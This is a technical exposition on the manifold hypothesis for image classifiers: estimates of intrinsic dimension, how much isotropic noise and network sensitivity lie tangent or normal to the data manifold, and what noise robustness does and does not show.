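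CA-PCA is not reliable here either. The survey also covers 698 pictures of a sculpted face in which only two camera angles and the lighting vary, so d should be 3. CA-PCA gave 25.7, while the distance-based methods gave 3.5 to 5.9. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux suggest that CA-PCA overestimates d because many directions with small but nonzero variance add up. Still, the diffusion estimate of 66 for the digit "1" is much closer to 85 than to 8 or 15.

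### Conclusions that hold for any of these estimates

By every estimate in the table, at least 80% of the energy of isotropic noise is normal to the manifold. For ImageNet, the tangent fraction would be only 2.9% even if d were 100 times Pope and colleagues' highest value.

The claim that noise is *nearly perpendicular* to the manifold is less secure. The typical angle between the noise and the tangent space is 84° for the digit "1" if d = 8, 71° for the same digit if d = 85, and 64° for the digit "9" with d = 152. The length of the noise's tangent part, σ√d, is also uncertain, but less so than the energy fraction. At σ = 0.1, the length is 0.28 for d = 8 and 0.92 for d = 85. These lengths differ by a factor of about three, while the energy fractions differ by a factor of about eleven.

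Some small greyscale images may not fit the pattern. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* also covers Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28×28 pictures of clothing, and estimates d at 596 for pullovers, which would make 76% of the noise energy tangent. Kamkari and colleagues estimate an average d of about 170 for Fashion-MNIST, or 22% of D, so the pullover figure may be an overestimate. But fabric texture can vary in many ways, and the geometry does not guarantee that d is much smaller than D.

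### When there is no sharp boundary

All these methods estimate a single number d that separates the directions in which the data vary from those in which they don't. Real data rarely have such a gap. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_D$ be the variances of the data along their principal directions, the perpendicular axes that successively capture as much variance as possible. For data on a flat d-dimensional surface, the first d variances are positive and the rest are zero, but for real images the variances fall gradually. Isotropic noise puts on average 1/D of its energy in each principal direction, regardless of the data's variance there, but no particular cutoff separates the tangent directions from the rest.

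It makes more sense to ask which directions vary more than the noise does. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux note that the term "effective dimension" has no standard definition. A useful one at noise level σ is

$$d_{\mathrm{eff}}(\sigma) = \sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\sigma^2}.$$

A direction contributes nearly 1 to the sum if its variance λ_i is far above σ², one half if λ_i = σ², and nearly 0 if λ_i is far below σ². If d of the variances are far above σ² and the rest are zero, the sum is close to d. Each term is also the shrinkage factor in Zhang and colleagues' denoiser for Gaussian data.

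If D = 3,072 and λ_i = 1/i², the terms become 1/(1+σ²i²), and their sum is about π/(2σ) as long as 1/σ is large but well below D. At σ = 0.1 the effective dimension is about 15, or 0.5% of D. At σ = 0.01 it is about 153, or 5%. The data are the same in both cases, but about ten times as many directions have variance above that of the weaker noise.

Estimates of d also depend on scale, because the estimators have their own noise levels or neighbourhood sizes. Kamkari and colleagues tested their method on points from the surface of a thin ring-shaped tube. They got d = 2 with little noise but d = 1 with more, because the noise hid the tube's thickness. For Gaussian data, their formula gives exactly $d_{\mathrm{eff}}(\sigma)$ at the data mean and a larger value everywhere else. *Minimax Rate for Diffusion-Guided Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation based on Fokker-Planck Equation* (2026) analyses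 the same estimator and describes an error in its estimates that depends on the noise level.

*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (2024) has the same issue. It estimates d for CIFAR-10 and three sets of photographs of faces and animals by counting the directions in which a denoiser's output responds appreciably to its input. This count changes with the noise level, and the paper uses the lowest count.

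Some of the disagreement over MNIST may therefore come from measuring at different scales, but not all of it can, since the MLE also estimated fewer than 40 dimensions for synthetic images that had exactly 100.

### Image spectra

The Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low spatial frequencies describe broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies describe fine detail. With suitable scaling, the patterns are perpendicular axes, so independent Gaussian pixel noise has the same average energy in each. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, averaged the spectra of the CIFAR-10 validation images and found them concentrated at low frequencies, while Gaussian noise was spread evenly. Most of the noise energy therefore goes into fine patterns in which photographs vary little.

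If the statistics of images were the same at every position in the frame, the wave patterns would be the principal directions, and the power at each frequency would be its λ_i. Photographs satisfy this only roughly, since skies tend to be at the top, but it gives an idea of how fast λ_i falls. A common approximation is that power is proportional to 1/f², where f is the frequency. In a two-dimensional image, the number of patterns with frequency below f grows as f², so the i-th largest variance is proportional to 1/i. This is a much slower decline than 1/i², and it makes a large difference for D = 3,072:

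| σ | $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ for λ_i = 1/i² | Share of D | $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ for λ_i = 1/i | Share of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.04% | 7.6 | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 15 | 0.5% | 345 | 11% |
| 0.01 | 153 | 5% | 2,679 | 87% |

In both cases the largest variance is 1, so noise with σ = 0.01 has a hundredth of the standard deviation of the strongest pattern. With the slower decline, noise this weak is smaller than the data's variation in most directions.

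These figures overstate the number of tangent directions if the manifold is curved, because a curve can wind through many dimensions and still have d = 1. Stanczuk and colleagues test their method on the curve (sin t, sin 2t, …, sin 100t) in 100-dimensional space. The method correctly estimates one dimension, but $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ at σ = 0.1 is 98, because over a full period the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1/2.

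The formula for $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ still gives an upper limit. For Gaussian data, the best possible denoiser leaves a mean squared error of $\sigma^2 d_{\mathrm{eff}}(\sigma)$. A linear denoiser achieves that error on any data with the same variances, and the best denoiser does at least as well. Dividing the best denoiser's error by $\sigma^2$ gives a count of dimensions that accounts for curvature. On a smooth manifold, this count approaches $d$ as $\sigma$ goes to zero, because a denoiser cannot remove the tangent part of the noise.

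A direction with little variance can still matter to a classifier. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet photographs filtered to keep only the high frequencies. The networks achieved more than 50% accuracy, even though the remaining detail was nearly invisible to people.

### Enlarging an image

Enlarging an image by copying or interpolating its pixels raises D but not d. Pope and colleagues used this to separate the effects of d and D. They resized generated images whose d was at most 128 to widths from 16 to 256 pixels, which raised D from 768 to 196,608 and lowered the upper limit on d/D from 17% to 0.07%. The number of training images a network needed to reach a given test error hardly changed, so lowering d/D by raising D alone did not make the classification task easier.

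The effective dimension, however, grows when pixels are duplicated and σ per pixel stays the same. Replacing every pixel with a 2×2 block of copies multiplies each λ_i by four, which changes $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ as much as halving σ would. In the 1/i² example with σ = 0.1, the effective dimension doubles from about 15 to 31 while D goes from 3,072 to 12,288, so the effective fraction falls by half rather than to a quarter.

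Taking new photographs at higher resolution can raise d, depending on what varies between them. Pottier and colleagues use 477 frames from a camera turning through a full circle in an office. At 128×128 pixels in colour, D is 49,152, but d is 1 because only the camera's angle varies. A sharper camera would record more detail, but the angle would still determine every pixel. In photographs of many different scenes, the finer detail can vary independently of the coarse picture and may add dimensions.

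In real datasets, d seems to grow more slowly than D. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* reports that shrinking the images reduced D faster than d for some datasets. Pope and colleagues shrank ImageNet images to 32×32, which makes D 49 times smaller, and estimated d at about 15 to 22 for pairs of classes. That is roughly half their estimate for the full-size dataset, so d/D rises from about 0.02% to between 0.5% and 0.7%. Some of the drop in d may come from using two classes instead of a thousand.

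### Manifolds of different dimension

If the data form several manifolds, the local dimension d(x) depends on which manifold contains the image x, and the tangent fraction of the noise at x is d(x)/D. By Stanczuk and colleagues' estimates, 8% of the noise energy lies along the manifold for a "1" and 19% for a "9". The same noise therefore moves a "9" about 1.5 times as far along its manifold as it moves a "1".

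A single d for the whole dataset can then be misleading, and its value depends on how one averages the local dimensions. Stanczuk and colleagues tested their method on data from a 10-dimensional sphere and a 30-dimensional one, and it gave 10 or 31 depending on the starting point. If half the data lay on each sphere, the mean dimension would be 20, although no data point has a 20-dimensional neighbourhood. Pope and colleagues average the inverses of the local estimates and then invert the result, which would give 15 even if every local estimate were exact. The mean tangent fraction over a dataset is the ordinary mean of d(x) divided by D, so their averaging underestimates this fraction whenever the local dimension varies.

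## Does the network's response to random noise also come mostly from normal directions?

In the ordinary image classifiers that researchers have measured, the response to random noise usually does come mostly from normal directions, but the geometry of the noise doesn't guarantee this. The tangent part of the noise has little energy, but it could still cause most of the change in output if the network were sensitive enough to it. How sensitive the network would have to be depends on d and D.

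### Splitting the response

For small noise, the output changes by Jε = JP_Tε + JP_Nε. The squared length of this change is

$$\|J\varepsilon\|^2 = \|JP_T\varepsilon\|^2 + \|JP_N\varepsilon\|^2 + 2\,(JP_T\varepsilon)\cdot(JP_N\varepsilon).$$

The tangent and normal parts of Gaussian noise are independent and have mean zero, so the last term averages to zero. The calculation that gave σ²‖J‖_F² for the full noise works for each of the other terms, with JP_T or JP_N in place of J:

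$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\varepsilon\|^2 = \sigma^2\left(\|JP_T\|_F^2 + \|JP_N\|_F^2\right).$$

In a single draw the tangent and normal responses can reinforce or cancel each other, so the split holds only on average.

The tangent share α is the fraction of the average response that comes from tangent directions:

$$\alpha = \frac{\|JP_T\|_F^2}{\|J\|_F^2}.$$

In the circle example, J = (−4, 3, 0) has α = 1 and J = (0, 0, 5) has α = 0. For functions with a single output, Srinivas and colleagues prove that the response to the normal part of the noise, divided by the response to all the noise, approaches 1−α as the noise shrinks.

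Let $s_T = \|JP_T\|_F^2/d$ be the mean squared sensitivity per tangent direction and $s_N = \|JP_N\|_F^2/(D-d)$ the same quantity per normal direction. Then

$$\alpha = \frac{d\,s_T}{d\,s_T + (D-d)\,s_N}.$$

If the network treats all directions alike, α is d/D. The tangent and normal responses are equal when $s_T/s_N = (D-d)/d$, which is 117 for D = 3,072 and d = 26. Because $s_T$ and $s_N$ are squared quantities, a ratio of 117 means the output changes 10.8 times as much for a tangent step as for a normal step of the same length.

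| $s_T/s_N$ | Ratio of output changes | Tangent share α |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.85% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 7.9% |
| 117 | 10.8 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 32 | 90% |

Even if a network is three times as sensitive along the manifold as across it, 92% of its response to random noise can therefore still come from normal directions.

The balance ratio depends on d, so uncertainty about d makes the ratio uncertain too. For MNIST it is 77 if d = 10 but only 5 if d = 130, so the same network might seem to respond mostly to normal noise or mostly to tangent noise, depending on which estimate of d we use. For ImageNet with d = 43, the ratio is about 3,500, or 59 in terms of output change.

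### What training leaves alone

Suppose the first layer of a network computes z = Wx + b. By the chain rule, J = AW, where A contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to z. For a training input x_i, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is $\delta_i x_i^\top$, where δ_i is the derivative of the loss with respect to z. Every row of this matrix is a multiple of x_i, so gradient descent only adds combinations of training inputs to the rows of W. If a direction v is perpendicular to all the training inputs, training leaves Wv at its random initial value. The response Jv = AWv can still change, because A depends on the later layers.

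Linear regression shows how much this matters. Let f(x) = w · x, and let the training inputs span a d-dimensional flat subspace through the origin, which is then also the tangent space at every point. One step of gradient descent on half the mean squared error, with learning rate η, is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (w_t\cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i.$$

Projecting both sides onto the normal space removes the sum, since $P_N x_i = 0$. The normal part of w therefore stays at $P_N w_0$ forever, while the tangent part converges to the least-squares solution w* within the subspace. The Jacobian of f is just w, so after training

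$$\alpha = \frac{\|w^*\|^2}{\|w^*\|^2 + \|P_N w_0\|^2}.$$

If D = 3,072, d = 26 and the initial weights are drawn independently with variance 1/D, a common choice, then the normal part of w has an expected energy of 0.99. Suppose the two classes, with labels −1 and +1, lie at −5 and +5 along one tangent direction, and the other tangent directions carry no information about the label. Then w* has length 0.2 and energy 0.04, so α is about 4%. The regression predicts every label perfectly, but about 96% of its response to noise comes from the normal part of w, which training never changed.

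Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, changes this result. With decay strength κ, t steps multiply the normal part by about $e^{-\eta\kappa t}$. When ηκt = 2, its energy is 1.8% of the initial value and α has risen to 69%, as long as κ is too weak to shrink w* noticeably. With further training, α approaches 1. Srinivas and colleagues also note that, with weight decay, the best linear weights are a combination of the training inputs, so normal noise has no effect on the output. Starting from w = 0 has the same effect without decay, and training on noisy inputs also shrinks the normal part.

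When data has no sharp boundary between tangent and normal directions, how long the initial weights persist depends on how quickly training changes them in each direction. Along a principal direction of centred data with variance λ_i, the difference between the current weight and its final value shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, where η is the learning rate and t is the number of steps. With η = 0.01, after 10,000 steps the difference is practically zero where the variance is 1, but 99% of it remains where the variance is 0.0001.

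*Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (Melamed and Caruana, 2023) summarizes earlier work by Melamed and colleagues on neural networks whose training data lie on a linear subspace. In these networks, the normal part of the gradient stays close to its initial value, and its length doesn't shrink as D grows. If the distances between inputs are of order √D, the average slope between two inputs need only be of order 1/√D. A tangent gradient no larger than that slope would make α of order 1/D, even smaller than d/D.

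Melamed and Caruana then prove that two-layer networks trained from different random starts have nearly uncorrelated normal gradients at the same input. When most directions are normal, the cosine similarity is at most of order $1/\sqrt{D-d}$, or about 0.02 for D−d = 3,046. This suggests comparing gradients across separately trained networks as a check, since leftover initial weights can't explain what those gradients have in common. The comparison doesn't require an estimate of the tangent space. Melamed and Caruana used it to find influential words in film reviews, keeping words whose gradients agreed across networks and were not unusually long. In a negative review, this selected phrases such as "poor story line", whereas ranking by gradient length selected neutral words. These examples are encouraging but don't measure α.

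### Why the argument weakens for real images

The span of the training inputs is usually much larger than the tangent space at any one of them. On the curve (sin t, sin 2t, …, sin 100t), for example, updates can change the weights in all 100 directions, 99 of which are normal at any point. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 span almost all of the 3,072-dimensional input space. So training can add sensitivity to normal directions as well as leave existing sensitivity in place.

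The argument is even weaker for convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. Their first-layer weights act on small patches, and a 3×3 colour patch has only 27 entries. Patches from photographs vary in all 27 directions, so training can change the filter weights in every direction. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, also rescales the update for each weight separately, which can move the overall update out of the span of the inputs. There is therefore good reason to expect a small α for a fully connected network trained without weight decay on nearly flat data, but for a convolutional network trained on photographs, α has to be measured.

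### Why high accuracy does not settle α

If data lie exactly on a manifold, a classifier's accuracy depends only on its outputs there. Srinivas and colleagues note that even the best possible classifier is undefined off the manifold, so perfect accuracy doesn't limit how strongly a network responds to noise in normal directions.

*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where training itself leads to a mixture. The manifold is a closed curve along the edges of a D-dimensional cube, alternating between steps along the first coordinate and along others. The label is the sign of the first coordinate. The classifier that separates the classes by the widest margin makes no errors and responds only to the first coordinate. Its gradient is therefore tangent to the curve on about half of it, where α = 1, and normal on the other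 half, where α = 0.

They also give a condition under which the ideal classifier has α = 1 everywhere. Suppose that real data scatter slightly around the manifold and that the density of each class falls off with distance in the same way:

$$p(x \mid y=i) = h(\mathrm{dist}(x))\; p_{\mathcal M}(x_{\mathcal M} \mid y=i),$$

where $x_{\mathcal M}$ is the nearest point on the manifold. The factor h cancels when one calculates the probability of each class given x. A small normal step leaves $x_{\mathcal M}$ where it was, so it doesn't change these probabilities. If one class scatters more widely than another, h no longer cancels, and distance from the manifold becomes evidence about the class.

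### Measurements on generated digits

Bordt and colleagues studied explanations of image classifiers, pictures that mark the pixels responsible for a prediction, and wanted to know how much of the gradient lies in the tangent space. To compute the tangent space exactly, they trained an autoencoder on MNIST and used it to generate 32×32 digits (D = 1,024), each from ten random numbers. The derivatives of an image with respect to those ten numbers span its tangent space, so d = 10.

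They then trained a small convolutional network, which classified more than 99% of test digits correctly, and calculated the gradient of the predicted class's raw score. On average, the tangent part of the gradient was 0.31 times as long as the whole gradient, compared with about 0.1 for a random vector. Because α is a share of energy, we square these numbers to get about 10% for the network and 1% for a random vector. (The true mean of α is a little higher, because squaring an average gives slightly less than averaging the squares.) The network's squared sensitivity is thus about 11 times as high per tangent direction as per normal direction, but it would have to be 101 times as high for the tangent and normal directions to contribute equally in total.

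Adversarial training, which trains the network on worst-case perturbations of its training images, raised the mean length fraction to 0.68. That corresponds to an α of about 46%, or slightly more after allowing for variation between images, so tangent and normal directions contribute about equally. Adversarial training also raised the fraction on the other datasets where it was tried.

At the start of training, the fraction matched that of a random vector. It rose quickly in the early steps, then fell as the ordinary network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training prevented the fall. The fraction also rose when Bordt and colleagues replaced the labels with random ones, so part of the alignment comes from the images alone. This agrees with the argument about weight updates, which are built from training inputs whatever the labels are. But leftover initial weights don't explain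 the later fall. Fitting the last difficult examples may rely on directions that are normal to the manifold at most images but still lie within the span of the data.

Bordt and colleagues found a smaller tangent fraction when they enlarged the digits to 256×256 pixels by interpolation. They conjecture that alignment is harder to achieve when d/D is smaller. But they also switched to a much larger network, so the comparison can't separate the effect of D from that of the architecture.

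### Measurements on photographs

Bordt and colleagues passed the CIFAR-10 photographs through an autoencoder that compresses each to 144 numbers, and trained a classifier on the reconstructions. The classifier reached 94% accuracy. For a pool of 15 images from their study with human viewers, the mean length fraction of the gradient was 0.27, which makes α about 7%. A random vector's α would be 4.7%, so the gradient was only slightly more tangent than random.

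Srinivas and colleagues trained another type of network, ResNet-18, on the original CIFAR-10 photographs and used an autoencoder to estimate a 128-dimensional tangent space. They perturbed each image by a fixed length, once in a random tangent direction and once in a random normal direction, and compared the changes in output. Networks trained with little or no regularization responded more strongly to the normal perturbation. For small perturbations, this means $s_T$ is below $s_N$, so α is below d/D = 4.2%.

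| Network | D | d | α | $s_T/s_N$ | Ratio for balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bordt and colleagues, digits, ordinary | 1,024 | 10 | about 10% | 11 | 101 |
| Bordt and colleagues, digits, adversarial training | 1,024 | 10 | about 46% | 87 | 101 |
| Bordt and colleagues, CIFAR-10 reconstructions, ordinary | 3,072 | 144 | about 7% | 1.6 | 20 |
| Srinivas and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ordinary | 3,072 | 128 | below 4.2% | below 1 | 23 |

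The CIFAR-10 results differ on whether an ordinary network is more sensitive per tangent direction or per normal direction. This may be because some experiments used autoencoder reconstructions, which lack texture and sharp edges found in the original photographs. A network trained on the originals can learn to use the detail that the autoencoder discards, and the measurement then counts its response to that detail as a response to normal directions. The experiments also used different architectures and perturbation sizes. In all of them, normal directions account for more than 90% of the response.

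Srinivas and colleagues also trained networks with increasing amounts of three kinds of regularization: a penalty on the gradient's length, noise added to the inputs, and adversarial training. In each case the normal response fell steadily while the tangent response at first stayed about the same. They explain this by splitting the gradient penalty into its tangent and normal parts. Shrinking the tangent gradient makes it harder for the network to tell the training images apart, but shrinking the normal gradient does not. With even heavier regularization, the tangent response fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply.

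At moderate strengths, the network responded less to a normal perturbation than to a tangent perturbation of the same length. Where the two responses are equal ($s_T = s_N$), 96% of the response to isotropic noise is still normal. Tangent directions would contribute half only if a tangent step changed the output 4.8 times as much as a normal step of the same length. Srinivas and colleagues call networks "relatively off-manifold robust" once the normal response is smaller than the tangent response. This is correct per unit of length but easy to misread as a claim about where the noise response comes from.

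### Alignment in hidden layers

Kang, Richards and Sabatini (2026), in *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation*, found a related alignment inside a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They study learning rules that a brain might plausibly use, which add noise to a layer's activity to find out how that layer affects the output. For each hidden layer, they calculated the principal components of the activations and the Jacobian of the output with respect to those activations. Over 100 epochs of training, the leading components came to account for a large part of the Jacobian. This held across five random seeds, although capturing a given share of the Jacobian took substantially more components than capturing the same share of the activations' variance.

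Their explanation is again that updates to the weights after a layer are combinations of that layer's past activations. This doesn't imply that the Jacobian at the input lies in the tangent space, because the principal components cover every direction in which activations vary across the dataset, including directions normal to the surface at any given point.

Kang and colleagues define the same α for a hidden layer, with n units in place of D and d principal components in place of the tangent space. They ask when noise confined to those d directions is better for estimating the gradient than isotropic noise. After k noise samples, the expected squared cosine between the estimated and true gradients is approximately

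$$\frac{\alpha k}{k+d+1} \;\;\text{(confined)}, \qquad \frac{k}{k+n+1} \;\;\text{(isotropic)}.$$

When k is small, confined noise gives a higher squared cosine than isotropic noise if α > d/n, a condition that trained networks reportedly satisfy easily. This condition is equivalent to $s_T > s_N$, so it is much weaker than α > 1/2. Suppose that n = 3,072, d = 26 and α = 10%, so that 90% of the response to isotropic noise comes from outside the subspace. After 100 samples, the squared cosine is about 0.08 with confined noise and 0.03 with isotropic noise. Isotropic noise catches up only after about 310 samples. An experimenter can therefore benefit from working within the manifold even when the network responds mostly to directions outside it.

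### Does a small number of sensitive directions imply a large α?

*Neural Expansion* (2026) states that in a network trained on CIFAR-10, typically only 10 to 15 singular values of the Jacobian J are significantly above zero. The singular value decomposition writes J as a sum of terms $\mu_i u_i v_i^\top$, where the v_i are perpendicular unit vectors in input space and the singular value μ_i is the network's sensitivity along v_i. The network is therefore significantly sensitive along only 10 to 15 of these 3,072 directions. They aren't necessarily the tangent directions, even though their number is close to the lowest nearest-neighbour estimate of d for CIFAR-10, which is 13.

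However, singular values contain no information about orientation. In terms of the decomposition,

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i^2\,\|P_T v_i\|^2}{\sum_i \mu_i^2},$$

so α is a weighted average of the tangent fractions of the vectors v_i. If those vectors point in random directions, α is d/D on average, whether there is one large singular value or a thousand. The functions with J = (−4, 3, 0) and J = (0, 0, 5) both have a single non-zero singular value, equal to 5, and their values of α are 1 and 0.

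Architecture also partly explains a low count. A classifier with ten outputs has at most ten non-zero singular values, even before training. *Neural Expansion* avoids that limit by using the Jacobian of the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. But in its fully connected CIFAR-10 network this layer has 1,024 units, so at least 2,048 of the 3,072 input directions have a singular value of zero regardless of training. The evidence for the count is also thin, because the appendix that *Neural Expansion* cites covers only MNIST and gives no threshold for a significant value. The MNIST network had 512 non-zero singular values, the maximum possible with its 512-unit penultimate layer.

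Another experiment in *Neural Expansion* is more closely related to orientation. It projects the difference between two images onto the most sensitive directions, and the top five typically capture 20–40% of the difference. Five random directions among MNIST's 784 would capture 0.6% of the energy, or 8% of the length. The sensitive directions therefore overlap with how images differ, which makes an α above d/D plausible. However, the straight line between two distinct images may point well away from the tangent space at either end.

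### How far errors in the tangent space could change the answer

All the ordinary networks in the table respond mostly to the normal part of the noise, while the adversarially trained digit classifier is close to balance. An α near 1 has been shown only for idealized cases, such as linear regression with weight decay, although strongly regularized networks on CIFAR-10 may get closer to 1 than the digit classifier does. In these experiments α is an average over images, so individual images may fall on the other side of the balance point.

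The digit results don't depend on an estimated tangent space, but an autoencoder's tangent space for photographs may point in slightly wrong directions. If each estimated direction is tilted by an angle θ toward a random normal direction, the measured share is on average

$$\alpha' = \alpha\cos^2\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{d}{D-d}\,\sin^2\theta.$$

The second term is small when d is much smaller than D, so tilting mostly makes α look too low. A tilt of 30° would turn a true value of 67% into about 50%. The tilt would have to be about 71° to turn a true 50% into the 7% measured on CIFAR-10 reconstructions, and an autoencoder that inaccurate could hardly produce recognizable images.

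Missing dimensions are a more serious problem. Suppose that the 128 directions in the experiment by Srinivas and colleagues are all correct and carry 4.2% of the response, but that the photographs also vary in 300 directions that the autoencoder ignores. If the squared sensitivity in those 300 directions were eight times that in the truly normal ones, the real α would be 50%. The output would then change only 2.8 times as much in those directions as in the normal ones for a step of the same size. This is plausible, given how well Yin and colleagues' networks did with high-frequency detail alone. The digit experiment avoids the problem by giving every image exactly ten degrees of freedom, but real handwritten digits may have many more.

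## What does robustness to random noise show?

If random noise barely changes a network's output, the network's average response over all D directions is small. That average only loosely limits its response along the data manifold, where the pictures in a dataset differ from one another and their labels change.

### Three networks and one noise test

Two hypothetical networks, A and B, both have D = 3,072 and d = 26. Network A has a squared sensitivity of 1 in every direction, so any small step changes its output by the length of the step. Network B has a squared sensitivity of 118 in each tangent direction and 0 in each normal direction. The squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian is 3,072 for A and 26 × 118 = 3,068 for B, so their mean squared responses to noise differ by about 0.1%. But a small step along the manifold changes B's output 10.9 times as much as A's.

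Network C has the opposite pattern. Its squared sensitivity is 4 in each normal direction and only 0.01 in each tangent direction.

| Network | Squared sensitivity per tangent direction | Squared sensitivity per normal direction | Mean squared response to noise, σ = 0.01 | Output change for a tangent step of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.307 | 0.10 |
| B | 118 | 0 | 0.307 | 1.09 |
| C | 0.01 | 4 | 1.218 | 0.01 |

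C responds most to noise but is also the most stable along the manifold. The lightly regularized CIFAR-10 networks that Srinivas and colleagues measured show the same pattern, though probably much more weakly. C would be a poor choice for photographs taken in bad light, where the sensor adds noise to every pixel. On clean photographs, its output would vary less than A's when the camera angle or lighting changes.

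(A classifier with ten outputs can't be equally sensitive in 3,072 directions, because its Jacobian has at most ten non-zero singular values. For such a network the sensitivities in the table would be averages over the tangent and normal directions, and the mean responses to noise would be the same.)

A noise test puts some limit on the tangent response. The tangent part of the squared Frobenius norm can't exceed the whole, so the mean squared sensitivity per tangent direction is at most D/d times the mean over all directions. B reaches this limit. The limit gets looser as d/D shrinks. D/d is 118 here, but about 3,500 for ImageNet with d = 43. If a single tangent direction accounts for the entire response, the squared sensitivity in that direction is D times the mean over all directions.

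An experimenter could distinguish A from B by recording the spread of the squared response across noise draws. A's squared response is the sum of 3,072 independent contributions of equal average size, so its standard deviation is only 2.6% of its mean. B's is the sum of 26, so its standard deviation is 28% of its mean. But a network with 26 equally sensitive directions normal to the manifold would have the same spread as B, because the spread depends on how many directions are sensitive, not on whether they lie along the manifold.

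Even a direct measurement of the tangent response wouldn't show that B is a bad classifier. A digit classifier has to respond to the changes that turn a "3" into an "8", but it shouldn't respond to a thicker pen, and both changes lie along tangent directions. One would have to know which tangent directions cause the response. Researchers who count wrong labels under noise, instead of measuring changes in output, also need to know the distance to the decision boundary.

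### The penalty that noisy training adds

Adding noise to the training inputs is a common way to make a network robust to noise. For small noise and squared loss, it is nearly the same as training on clean inputs with a penalty on the gradient. Jacobsen and colleagues credit this result to a 1995 paper by Christopher Bishop.

Take a network with one output f(x) and a training example with target y. Let g be the gradient of f at x and H the matrix of second derivatives. For a small noise vector ε,

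$$f(x+\varepsilon) \approx f(x) + g\cdot\varepsilon + \tfrac12\,\varepsilon^\top H\varepsilon.$$

Subtracting y, squaring, and keeping terms up to second order in ε gives

$$(f(x+\varepsilon)-y)^2 \approx (f-y)^2 + 2(f-y)\,g\cdot\varepsilon + (g\cdot\varepsilon)^2 + (f-y)\,\varepsilon^\top H\varepsilon.$$

Averaged over the noise, the second term on the right vanishes, $(g\cdot\varepsilon)^2$ becomes $\sigma^2\|g\|^2$, and $\varepsilon^\top H\varepsilon$ becomes σ² times the trace of H. The expected loss is therefore approximately

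$$(f-y)^2 + \sigma^2\left(\|g\|^2 + (f-y)\,\mathrm{tr}\,H\right).$$

(Jacobsen and colleagues put an additional factor of ½ on the term with the trace. This appears to be a slip, but it doesn't affect their argument because they then drop the term.)

The trace term is zero if the network fits the training example exactly. It can be large early in training, and it can be negative, in which case training favors curvature. *Improving Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning with Noise Stability Regularization* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by penalizing the squared change in output between the clean and the noisy input. For small noise this penalty is σ²‖J‖_F² on average, which can't be negative and doesn't involve the label.

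Once the trace term is gone, the remaining penalty splits in the same way as the response to noise:

$$\sigma^2\|g\|^2 = \sigma^2\|P_T\, g\|^2 + \sigma^2\|P_N\, g\|^2.$$

A given amount of squared sensitivity incurs the same penalty whether it is tangent or normal, so A and B would be penalized equally. However, as Srinivas and colleagues argue, only tangent sensitivity helps the network tell the training images apart, so most of the sensitivity that noisy training removes should be normal.

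The linear regression whose normal weights stayed at their initial values shows how large the effect can be. After training on clean inputs, the tangent weights had energy 0.04 and the normal weights had energy 0.99. If we now add fresh noise with σ = 0.1 at every step and use a learning rate of η = 0.01, the normal weights shrink as $e^{-\eta\sigma^2 t}$, where t is the number of steps. After 30,000 steps their energy is about 0.0025, while the tangent weights have shrunk by less than 0.1%. The mean squared response to noise has fallen by 96%, but the response to movement along the manifold is practically unchanged. The model would look far more robust on a noise test, even though a rotation or a change in lighting would affect its output about as much as before.

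Srinivas and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 at moderate noise levels, where the response normal to the manifold fell first. Better noise robustness after training with noise is therefore weak evidence that a network is more stable along the manifold.

### Noise added only in normal directions

In *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, He, Tsai and Ward (2022) study only the part of the noise perpendicular to the data. Their data lie on a flat d-dimensional subspace, and the target depends only on position within it. They add noise of standard deviation σ in the D−d perpendicular directions, then examine how much the trained network's output changes when an input moves off the subspace.

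Training without noise leaves the part of the first layer's weights that is normal to the data manifold at its initial value. In one experiment with an MNIST classifier, changing the first-layer weights along a direction in which the training images hardly vary changed the output for a picture of a "2" only when the picture was also moved in that direction.

The later layers can still change the response to a normal step. He and colleagues prove that these layers can increase or decrease it in deep linear networks, which are products of weight matrices with no nonlinear units. Updates to the later layers rescale the tangent and normal weights together. If the tangent weights start out too large, both shrink. If they start out too small, both grow, so training can increase the network's sensitivity to noise even when the data is perfectly clean.

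With normal noise in the training data, the best linear weights do have a small normal part, but only if there are enough examples. He and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

$$\|w_N^*\| \le \frac{C}{\sigma\sqrt{N}},$$

where $w_N^*$ is the normal part of the weights, N is the number of training examples and C depends on the data and the target. The factor 1/√N comes from chance. In a finite sample, each noise coordinate has a small accidental correlation with the labels, of order 1/√N, and least squares fits it. The factor 1/σ appears because the noise coordinates themselves have size σ, so it takes a weight proportional to 1/σ for them to affect the output.

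Very weak noise can therefore make the best-fitting weights less stable than no noise. With N = 10,000, the bound is 0.1C for σ = 0.1 but 10C for σ = 0.001. In the second case, stopping training early would help, because gradient descent takes a long time to reach those large weights. The time it needs in the normal directions is proportional to 1/σ², which in the linear regression above means about 10,000 steps for σ = 0.1 and a million for σ = 0.01. Drawing new noise at every step also helps, because the number of different noisy examples then grows throughout training and chance correlations average out.

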